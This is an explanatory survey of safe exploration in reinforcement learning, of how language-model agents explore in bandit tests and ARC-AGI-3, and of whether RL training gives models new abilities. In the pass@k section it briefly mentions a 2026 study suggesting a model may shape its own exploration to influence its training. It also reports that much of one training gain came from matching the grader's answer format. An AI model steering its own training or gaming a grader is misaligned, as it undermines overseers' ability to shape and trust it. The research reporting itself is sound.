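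The proof depends on what the agent knows in advance: a safe place to start, the threshold $h$, the constant $L$, and a statistical model with trustworthy error ranges. If the true $L$ in the example were 4, performance at setting 3.3 could be as low as −0.6. If the designer chose $L=20$ to be careful, the first step would reach only 3.03. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) notes that some popular SafeOpt variants compute the safe set without a Lipschitz bound, so their safety depends on the statistical model. Even with a correct $L$, the agent can't cross an unsafe strip to a better region, so its guarantee covers only the settings it can reach safely.

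Being safe in a state and being able to return from it are separate requirements for exploration. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests both on a rover in a 120-by-70-meter area with a crater and a hill. When the method checked only whether states were safe, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only for the ability to return classified every state as reachable, including the crater. With the full method, the rover stayed out of the crater and explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach.

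### A limit on expected cost

In a constrained MDP, each action has a cost as well as a reward, and the goal is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total cost stays below a limit $d$. For a delivery robot, the cost might be 1 for each collision.

The agent has to learn the costs as well as the rewards, so it may exceed the limit while it learns. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) therefore measures two kinds of regret, one for lost reward and one for violations of the constraint. A guarantee that the average violation per episode approaches zero is weak when damage is permanent. If the total violation equals the square root of the number of episodes, it reaches 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, even though the average goes to zero.

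Other methods keep within the limit throughout, but they need more to start with. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, explain that these methods generally assume a safe fallback policy that satisfies the constraint with known slack, and a bound on how large a violation can be. Suppose the limit is an expected cost of 0.10 per episode, the fallback costs 0.04, and no policy can cost more than 1. The agent can run a completely untested policy with probability $q$ as long as

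$$q\cdot 1+(1-q)\cdot 0.04\le 0.10$$

which allows one episode in 16. If the fallback cost 0.09, the agent could do this only once in 91 episodes, so learning would be much slower. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, add that two leading methods of this type also rely on periodic resets and on seeing the costs.

The limit applies to an average, so the untested policy may still wreck the robot in the one episode in which the agent tries it. If the possible harm has no upper bound, the inequality rules out any such trial. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) divides the regret of a constrained agent into a part related to its safe starting policy and a part from learning to plan, so relying on the safe policy also adds regret.

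### Asking a mentor

An agent can learn about an action from an advisor without trying it. Kosoy assumes an advisor who never enters a trap and who takes the best action with at least some small probability. Suppose the advisor would press blue 10 per cent of the time in the good world and never in the bad world. If she presses blue once, the agent can rule out the bad world. If she presses red 50 times in a row, that is evidence for the bad world, because it would happen only 0.5 per cent of the time in the good world.

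Kosoy's agent uses posterior sampling but lets the advisor act whenever, under some hypothesis the agent still considers, the advisor would never take the proposed action. The number of delegations and the regret both grow more slowly than the agent's planning horizon. To get this result, Kosoy assumes that there are finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true.

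Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, drop the assumption that there are finitely many states. Their agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability and keeps the top ones until they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. When it acts for itself, it chooses the policy with the best worst case among these models:

$$\pi^\beta=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\beta}V_\nu^\pi$$

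The agent defers to the mentor if every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or if the mentor would do sufficiently better under a randomly sampled guess about the mentor and the world. In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers goes to zero.

Their safety result reverses the argument about the cliff. For any event $E$ that has never happened, consider a model that matches the true world until $E$ occurs and then pays zero forever. The evidence can't count against this model relative to the true one, because the two have made the same predictions so far. As long as the model is among those the agent considers, causing $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent avoids it or defers. If the model's prior probability is $w_E$, the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time on its own is at least

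$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

The agent doesn't need to be told that $E$ is harmful or given a description of $E$, but its models must be rich enough to detect the event. The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a billion, a 99 per cent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-11}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the true world and its matching model gain probability together.

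A sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never take an action that the mentor would never take, whether that action is harmful or beneficial. If the mentor never presses blue, the agent probably won't either. The agent can still improve on the mentor's choices among familiar actions. For example, if the mentor flips a coin between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of ½, the agent learns to favor the first. But the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models.

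A small experiment by Cohen, Catt and Hutter gives some evidence that mentors help. Their agent, Mentee, asks for help more often when it expects to learn more. They tested it on a 10-by-10 grid in which many squares were permanent traps, with a mentor that knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee let the mentor act for about 7 per cent of its steps. Averaged over 20 runs, it earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. However, Mentee is not guaranteed to be safe when it acts for itself, and the mentor had exactly the knowledge the task required.

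### When to ask

Plaut and colleagues (2024) measure success by multiplying together the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round. A risk of 0.1 per cent per round leaves about a 0.005 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 rounds. They therefore require the agent's total risk in excess of the mentor's to go to zero as the number of rounds grows.

In the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing fraction of rounds is provably nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor can avoid one with certainty. Avoiding catastrophe with so few requests becomes possible under two conditions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless. The agent must also be able to transfer advice between similar situations, so that an action the mentor took in one is almost as safe in another close by.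 The agent asks for help when its situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action it is considering.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In an MDP with traps, infinitely many states and no resets, their agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking goes to zero. The main difficulty is that this rate falls slowly. If $n$ numbers describe each situation, their bound on the number of questions over $T$ steps grows like $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 questions for $n=1$ and 530,000 for $n=10$. For a camera image, $n$ is in the thousands, although a good encoding may need far fewer numbers.

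Liaw and Plaut study an agent that has no mentor but can always decline to act, for a reward of zero. Acting earns a reward of at most 1, but its losses have no limit. The agent knows that acting is beneficial in one familiar situation and that the reward changes at a rate of at most $L$ with distance from it. At distance $r$, a trial therefore loses at most about $Lr$ on average, and the agent experiments only where that loss is small enough to accept. Its average regret goes to zero if the situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

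They also prove that this kind of caution is necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance from the familiar one is infinite, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution can't help if every situation is far from the familiar one, because the agent can't make even one trial at acceptable risk. No algorithm can then guarantee that average regret approaches zero.

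How much the distance between two cases tells an agent depends on how the cases are encoded. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray that measures 3 or 3.1 millimeters. If the cancer risk jumps at 3 millimeters, the two cases are close in size but carry very different risks, and advice about one could be fatal in the other. They reply that a better encoding would place the cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure distance to its nearest earlier case. But someone still has to supply that measure. If a warehouse robot's features don't record whether a truck is parked at the loading dock, a crossing with no truck there is at distance zero from an earlier, safe one, and the robot drives over the edge without asking for help.

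## How language model agents explore unfamiliar tasks

The agents described so far explore because their designers gave them a rule for it, such as a bonus for untried actions or a threshold for asking a mentor. A language model working as an agent often has no such rule. It reads a description of the task and a record of its past actions and their results, then writes its next action. Its weights stay fixed, so anything it learns about the task must be in the text it carries forward. If it explores, it does so because its training made exploring a likely continuation of that text.

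### Directed and random exploration

Psychologists distinguish two ways people explore. In directed exploration, a person picks an option because she is uncertain about it. In random exploration, her choices become noisier, so she sometimes picks an option that looks worse. UCB's bonus is a form of directed exploration. Thompson sampling explores through random draws, although the draws vary more for options whose values are more uncertain.

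Someone who picks the worse-looking option may be trying to learn about it, may have made a mistake, or may simply like the unknown. Wilson and co-authors (2014) designed the horizon task to tell these cases apart. A participant plays two slot machines, and the experimenters dictate her first four choices so that she sees either two results from each machine or three from one and one from the other. She then chooses freely, once in short games and six times in long ones. She knows in advance which kind she is playing.

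Information from the first free choice is useless in a short game because no later choice can benefit from it. The experimenters therefore compare that choice in short and long games. In long games, people pick a machine they have seen only once more often than they do in short ones, which shows directed exploration. When they have seen each machine twice, they also pick the one with the lower average more often in long games, which shows random exploration.

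Raising a language model's temperature makes its choices more random, but may add little exploration. At temperature 0, the model always writes its most probable next token, and higher temperatures make the probabilities more even. If a model has a 0.999 probability of pressing one button and a 0.001 probability of pressing another, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the probability of pressing the second only to about 0.03. The added randomness also doesn't depend on how much the model could still learn from either button.

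### GPT-4 and the five buttons

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* Newer models have since surpassed all three. The main problem had five buttons, one of which gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and the others 40 per cent. After each press, the researchers added the result to the prompt and asked for the next choice, usually for 100 rounds. They also varied the prompt by hinting that the model should explore, replacing the list of results with a summary, or asking the model to reason before answering.

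Total reward was too noisy to show whether a model explored. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward over ten runs than Thompson sampling, but in five of them it never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this a suffix failure, meaning that the agent never chooses the best option after some round. As with the greedy learner's lock-in, more rounds can't repair it. In 500-round runs, GPT-4 had a suffix failure more than 60 per cent of the time. In the second half of 100-round runs, the greedy policy had one 48 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for UCB and 1 per cent for Thompson sampling.

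An agent can have few suffix failures and still perform poorly. GPT-4 spread its presses almost evenly for the whole run when it was prompted for a probability for each button instead of a single choice. It kept pressing the best button without coming to favor it, and it earned much less than the standard algorithms.

Only one set-up avoided both problems. It used GPT-4 at temperature 0, a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation, a summary of each button's number of presses and average reward, and a repeated instruction to reason step by step. In 40 runs of 200 rounds each, its suffix failure rate was 3 per cent. The rate was 12 per cent when the raw list of results replaced the summary, but the difference is only about four runs, which is weak evidence that the summary helped. Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that a summary like this helps little when there are so many options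 or situations that the agent meets each one only a few times.

On an easier problem, with four buttons and a gap of 0.5, most GPT-4 set-ups avoided suffix failures. But they chose greedily in most rounds, and the greedy policy does well on that problem, so a good score on an easy bandit problem is little evidence that a model explores.

### Working out the right choice without making it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) identifies three causes in Gemma 2, an older family of open models, at sizes of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

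Greediness was the most widespread failure. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of the buttons on average and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. They tried almost no new buttons after round 10. With 20 buttons, even the largest models tried only 45 per cent. Without written reasoning, every model tried about a quarter of the ten buttons.

Frequency bias is a tendency to repeat whatever action appears most often in the prompt, regardless of its reward. To measure it, Schmied and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model picked the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, and the largest 14 per cent. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to continue patterns in text.

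The last cause is a failure to act on correct reasoning. The researchers asked the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's index and act on the result. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its calculations. When it did, it chose that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it chose the button with the highest index among those it had already tried (the paper's introduction gives 64 per cent). Those two choices differ only when UCB's button is one the model has never pressed, so most of the model's mistakes after a correct calculation were failures to try a new button.

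Another test supports this reading. When the researchers had the agent try every button once at the start, the largest model did almost as well as UCB, so it could use the results well enough once it had them.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the smallest model by reinforcement learning on bandit problems, reinforcing the reasoning and choices that led to high rewards. The share of buttons it tried rose by 12 percentage points, to about half. Adding a reward of 1 during training each time the model tried a new button raised the share to 70 per cent. The model still explored less well than the standard algorithms.

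Training can also lower regret while making lock-in more common. In *When Greedy Wins*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen 2.5, another older open model, on problems with five options. They rewarded one version whenever its choice matched UCB's and trained another on written examples of UCB's calculations. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model over 64 runs of 300 rounds each.

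| Agent | Rounds on the best option (%) | Runs that never chose it after round 150 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 63.1 | 0.0 |
| Trained on examples of UCB | 81.3 | 6.2 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 85.7 | 9.4 |
| UCB | 80.6 | 4.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Greedy policy | 71.7 | 25.0 |

The model rewarded for matching UCB chose the best option more often than UCB itself, but abandoned it for good in about six runs, against three for UCB. A possible cause is an error in the model's written reasoning. The UCB rule in this experiment gives an option tried $n$ times a bonus of $0.5\sqrt{\ln t/n}$, where $t$ is the number of rounds, but the model used $n+1$ in place of $t$. An option tried twice then keeps a bonus of 0.37 however many rounds pass, whereas under UCB its bonus would reach 0.84 by round 300. Without that growth, nothing prompts the agent to retry an option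 that started badly.

Chen and colleagues attribute the change to the reward for imitating UCB. Late in a run, UCB almost always picks the option with the best average, so a model can earn most of that reward by being greedy.

### Bandit tests of newer models

Studies published in 2026 also found early commitment in newer models, although those models have since been surpassed. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 on a choice between two options, X and Y. When each option had a 25 per cent chance of a reward, people divided their choices about evenly. At temperature 0, each model chose one option at least 80 per cent of the time in at least 90 per cent of its runs. At higher temperatures the models switched more often, but the overall pattern remained.

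Sticking to one option added no regret because both were equally good. When X gave a reward 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent, the models earned up to 74 rewards in 100 rounds, close to the maximum expected total of 75. But nearly all of them started with X by default, and X was the better option here. The models could write only one token per answer, so the test measured choices made without reasoning first.

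In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen 2.5 repeatedly passed arithmetic questions to one of two other agents, which answered correctly 60 and 50 per cent of the time. In many of the 30 runs, each model settled on one agent within the first few of 50 rounds and stayed with it, sometimes with the worse one. With success rates this close, the worse agent would look better about a quarter of the time even after 25 trials of each, so choosing it doesn't by itself show poor exploration. Stronger evidence is that the models committed after only a few results, while UCB kept testing both agents.

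In an ordinary bandit problem, each choice both earns reward and provides evidence. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) uses a task that separates the two. The task has four buttons that show red or green. One shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others half the time. A player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, with some buttons unavailable in each round, and is then scored only on whether they can name the biased one.

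The best strategy is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most likely to be the biased one. The biased button is five times less likely than an ordinary one to give a green result, so each green result makes it much less likely that the button pressed is biased. A player who follows this strategy and reasons perfectly identifies the biased button in 67.8 per cent of games. People identified it in about 61 per cent, and the best models, such as GPT-5 mini, did about as well as people.

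The researchers traced each player's lost accuracy by calculating how often a perfect reasoner would have been right using that player's own presses. Any shortfall from this figure comes from poor reasoning about the evidence, and the rest of the gap to the best strategy comes from poor choice of presses. In eight models tested with both low and high reasoning effort, more reasoning reduced the loss from poor reasoning by 10.9 percentage points and the loss from poor choice of presses by only 3.0. Several models matched or beat people at interpreting the evidence, but all of them chose their presses less well than people did, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one case.

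Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence. With extended reasoning, the button it was pressing after 15 rounds had, on average, a 61 per cent probability of being the biased one, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Results for GPT-5 therefore depend on the reasoning setting, and tests that allow only a short answer may underestimate what the model can do with time to reason.

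### Which goal to pursue

In all these tests, the researchers set the goal, but in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let the player choose it. Their game has six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients. In each of 144 rounds, the player picks a potion to attempt, guesses its recipe and learns whether the guess was right. A surprise test then covers all six potions, plus two new ones whose recipes the player can infer from the others.

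The 175 human participants gradually learned several recipes and often practiced them in rotation. They brewed the chosen potion correctly 40 per cent of the time while learning, and scored 64 per cent on the six familiar potions in the test. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during learning but did worse on the test, because they tended to find one recipe and repeat it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, but it did better when the task used acrobatic moves instead of potions. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost perfectly on the familiar potions.

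GPT-5 used minimal reasoning effort in the main experiment. Prompting it and Qwen3 to reason step by step reduced the drop in performance between learning and test, but hardly changed which goals GPT-5 chose. Molinaro and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on the same on-screen version that the human participants played, and reached the same overall conclusion.

Repeating a known recipe is reasonable if the aim is to succeed in each round, and nobody told the players that they would need all six recipes. The experiment therefore measures what a model tends to do when left to choose, more than what it could learn if asked. This tendency matters when people use language models to pick research questions or training tasks, because a model that keeps returning to what already works will propose few new ones.

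### Games without instructions

A bandit problem isolates the choice between exploring and exploiting, since the agent has nothing to navigate and its options are all in the prompt. Games are closer to real tasks, but an agent can score low in a game for reasons other than poor exploration. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (Sasso, Conserva et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o scored zero on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The model correctly described the goal of reaching the key but couldn't time its movements well enough to get there.

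Tests on a 5-by-5 grid separate navigation from search. When the prompt gave the location of the reward, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two early Gemini models, all now long out of date, reached it with few wasted moves. Without the location, they often revisited squares, even though the grid and the moves were the same in both cases. Telling them to use the record of visited squares helped but didn't solve the problem.

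ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, also withholds the rules and the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as a set of abstract, turn-based environments that an agent must explore to infer its goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists four abilities that the games test together: exploring, modeling how the game works, identifying a goal, and planning how to reach it. People can solve all the games the first time they see them.

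The software company MindStudio explains that the score depends on both whether an agent finishes and how efficiently it uses its actions compared with a human baseline. An agent that finds the solution after hundreds of random moves gets little credit. As with regret, every exploratory action counts against the agent, so a high score requires learning the rules from few actions.

At release, the best score by a leading model was 0.50 per cent, according to the paper's April revision. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16 per cent in July. In September, ARC Prize reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness. A harness is the program that connects a model to the game and determines what the model keeps between turns. On another harness, Astra scored 99.9 per cent. In OpenAI's announcement of the model, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency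 on 96 per cent of levels.

The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent on the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than it scored on the standard harness at maximum effort. Part of a low score may therefore come from lost memory, since an agent that forgets what an action did has to use another action to find out. TNW also warns against the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, because Sol's score came from the standard harness.

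Astra's results make it hard to argue that language models in general can't explore, as some readers concluded from bandit studies of older models. But they don't show that Astra would avoid suffix failures. ARC-AGI-3 rewards an agent for working out rules in as few actions as possible, while a noisy bandit problem requires it to return to an option that has given poor rewards so far. A model could be excellent at working out rules and still abandon a good option too early in a bandit problem.

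Designers can also put a rule for exploring in the program that runs the language model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Retrodict that records every frame of a game and acts on a guess about the rules only if the guess accounts for everything recorded so far. Another entry, Tycho, tests an executable model of the game against the evidence and uses it to plan, with a reported score of 100 per cent. Both agents played the public games, which the agents' designers could study in advance, and the scores are self-reported. The scores also measure a language model combined with its designers' program, so they don't show how well the language model would explore without that program.

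## Whether reinforcement learning finds strategies the base model lacked

The language model agents in the last section explored with fixed weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, so it might give a model strategies that the base model (the model training starts from) lacked. Researchers disagree about whether it does this or only makes the model use its existing strategies more often.

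### The sceptical argument

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, a model learning to solve maths problems writes a group of answers to each one, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If every answer in the group is wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

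The sceptical argument starts from this fact:

1. Training reinforces only answers that the model samples.
2. If the base model practically never samples a correct answer to a problem, no answer to that problem earns a reward.
3. Training therefore cannot teach the model to solve problems that the base model could not already solve.

A language model can in principle write any answer, so the probability of a correct one is normally above zero, but it may be too low for the number of samples. Suppose the model is given a problem 1,000 times and writes 16 answers each time. If a correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the model has an 80 per cent chance of sampling it at least once. If the probability is one in a billion, that chance is 0.0016 per cent.

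Sampling settings can give an answer a probability of exactly zero. Some trainers sample only from the model's five most probable tokens at each step, so the model cannot produce an answer that needs the sixth. Training on other answers may still move that token into the top five.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises, because they concern the base model, while the attempts used in training come from a model that changes with every update. Suppose a solution takes four steps, and the base model gets each step right 1 per cent of the time. It finds the solution once in 100 million attempts. If easier problems teach the model to get each step right half the time, it finds the solution in about 6 per cent of attempts and starts to earn rewards for it. The second premise also fails if trainers give partial credit for partly correct answers. The argument also assumes that the model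 does not adjust how it explores in order to influence its training, and a 2026 study casts doubt on that assumption.

### Counting solvable problems with pass@k

To find out what a model can solve at all, researchers give it many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Since $p$ is unknown, researchers sample $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how often $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ would include a correct one:

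$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, one success in 64 attempts gives an estimated pass@8 of 12.5 per cent.

Averaged over many problems, pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k for a large $k$ is closer to the share of problems that the model can solve at all. Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time, and training raises its success rate to 90 per cent on the first but lowers it to zero on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 5 to 45 per cent, while average pass@64 falls from 96 to 50 per cent.

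A model can fail a problem many times and still be able to solve it. One that succeeds 1 per cent of the time has a 53 per cent chance of failing 64 attempts in a row. But Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that even tokens picked at random would eventually spell out a correct solution, given an astronomically large number of attempts. Comparing two models is therefore meaningful only for a number of attempts that someone could actually make.

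### How much sampling poor coverage costs

Coverage is how much probability a base model gives to good answers. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it by the coefficient

$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the base model gives answer $y$ to problem $x$, and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the one that earns the most reward after a penalty for drifting from the base model. A high coefficient $C$ means poor coverage. For example, if the base model writes a certain proof once in a million attempts and the best policy writes it half the time, $C$ is at least 500,000.

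They prove that, to come close to the best policy, any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples from the model of at least the order of

$$\min\{C,\;e^{R_{\max}/\beta}\}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The second quantity appears because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move from the base model. With $R_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, it can make an answer at most about 485 million times as probable.

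The number of answers that someone must score is counted separately, and it need not depend on coverage. An algorithm with an exploration bonus can succeed with on the order of $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ scored answers, where $d$ is the number of features that describe an answer and $\varepsilon$ is the allowed shortfall in reward. But nobody knows how to run that algorithm in a reasonable time. Foster and his co-authors also show that changing only the training objective, as that bonus does, cannot achieve both a small number of scored answers and a reasonable running time. Their algorithm achieves both when coverage is good, by drawing extra samples from the base model to narrow the search.

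This supports a modest version of the sceptical argument. A rare answer can still be learned, but finding it can take about as many samples as finding it by luck. The proof covers only policies that multiply the base model's probabilities by a factor based on a fixed list of features, so it does not apply to a network that learns new features during training.

The running time can also fall sharply if the algorithm explores one token at a time. Suppose the best policy always writes a particular 100-token answer, and the base model gives each token in that answer a probability of ½. The ratio for the whole answer is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, but for each token it is only 2. Under additional assumptions about the features, Foster and colleagues give an algorithm whose running time depends on the ratio for single tokens. It needs to restart from partial answers, much as Go-Explore restarts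 from saved states.

### Entropy collapse

Training can use up the variety that it depends on. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

When a correct answer earns a reward, its tokens become more probable, so later answers resemble it more and other approaches become rarer. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse, because entropy falls as probability concentrates on fewer tokens. If two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69, but if one has 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. The collapse resembles the early commitment that language models show in bandit tests, but training changes the weights, so starting a new conversation does not undo it.

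Cui and co-authors (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, found that one curve fitted many training runs in which nobody had tried to control entropy:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

$R$ is the model's score on held-out problems, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the model and the data. The score rises as entropy falls, up to a ceiling of $b-a$ at zero entropy. With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.8$, a model with an entropy of 0.6 scores 0.44, and the ceiling is 0.60. The curve summarizes these runs, so a method that keeps entropy from falling might exceed the ceiling.

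The obvious remedy is to add an entropy bonus, $\alpha H$, to the objective. This often helps in a video game with ten possible actions, but a language model chooses from around 150,000 tokens, nearly all of them wrong at any given point. *TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the bonus gives each wrong token a little more probability, which adds up over so many tokens. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability of wrong tokens at each step. If one wrong token ruins an answer, the chance that an answer of $T$ tokens is not ruined is $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is 97 per cent at 32 tokens, 60 per cent at 512, and 0.03 per cent at 8,192.

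Their experiments with a model of 1.5 billion parameters fit this account. On Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, the weakest bonus helped when answers were limited to 32 tokens but not when the limit was 512. The strongest bonus lowered accuracy at the 512-token limit from 64 per cent to almost zero. On competition maths, every bonus they tried did harm once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. With a larger model, however, a mild bonus raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

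Huang and colleagues instead compute the bonus over only the most probable tokens, including just enough to reach a combined probability of 99 per cent. If a single token reaches that threshold, the bonus is zero. The method raised accuracy on Countdown by just under 3 points for both models, and on competition maths by about 1 point. A threshold of 99.9 per cent gave a smaller gain on Countdown, probably because it let in more bad tokens. The method preserves variety among continuations that are already plausible under the model, so it does not encourage the model to try very unlikely ones.

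In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025), Song, Kempe and Munos use another kind of bonus, which depends only on the final answer and is larger for answers the model has rarely given to a problem. In its simplest form, this is the usual count bonus, proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$, except that $N$ counts how often the model has given an answer instead of how often an agent has visited a state.

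A maths problem has countless possible written solutions but few plausible final answers, so final answers repeat often enough to count, while whole solutions rarely do. Because the bonus depends only on the final answer, rewording an old solution adds nothing to it, and two different methods that lead to the same number count as the same. A new wrong answer still gets a bonus. The bonus can't help with a proof, which has no separate final answer to count.

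### Evidence that training draws on what the base model can do

Yue and his co-authors tested the sceptical argument by comparing pass@k before and after training, mainly with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, two older open model families. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version at $k=128$. As training went on, pass@1 rose while pass@256 fell, as one would expect from entropy collapse.

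A model can also guess the correct final number after faulty reasoning. To check, the researchers read each model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it solved, with a success rate below 5 per cent. The base model wrote at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's performance on these problems.

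The results show that these training runs narrowed the range of problems the models could solve within a few hundred attempts, but they don't show that every run must do so. Many of the models had trained on standard maths problems, some of which the base models could already solve, and training on such problems rewards a model for repeating what works. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods, and they suggest that better exploration and interaction with an environment over several turns could improve them. They also report that distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, can add reasoning patterns that the base model lacked. The student doesn't have to find these solutions by sampling because they come from the teacher.

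Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked at individual problems instead of averages. They found 29 school-level maths problems that a small base model got wrong when it always wrote its most probable token, but got right after training. The base model solved all 29 when they sampled 64 attempts per problem.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The base model was already right on 23.5 per cent of single attempts at these 29 problems and solved 60 per cent of them within four attempts. It often solved these problems but missed them on its most probable attempt. The test supports the view that training makes existing solutions more reliable. But it can't show what training does on problems whose solutions the base model practically never samples, because the test included none.

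The same researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can often interpret, to examine what training had changed inside a model. The features that training had strengthened mostly concerned arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the markers around the final answer. Training raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the required format from 5.0 to 17.5 per cent, but accuracy regardless of format rose only from 27.5 to 30.8 per cent. Strengthening the same features directly in the base model, without training, produced a similar gain. Much of the apparent improvement therefore came from putting answers in a form the grading program accepted.

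Longer training had a larger effect. After 2,000 further steps, accuracy ignoring format had risen from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which Du and colleagues describe as a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. They also designed a synthetic test of whether training can create new features, but report no results from it.

### Search agents and the limit of 64 attempts

An agent that can look things up might gain more from training, because its actions bring in new information. Suppose a question asks for the nationality of a film's director. The agent must find out who the director is before it can search for their nationality. If it can search only once per attempt, more attempts don't help unless it guesses.

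In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore measure PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each attempt allows up to $T$ rounds of interaction. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 questions that required searching and tested it on three types of problem, with 100 new problems of each type. The table shows how many problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of search for the retrieval questions.

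| Type of problem | Base model | After training | Newly solved | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, without search or maths training | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Two searches, the second depending on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

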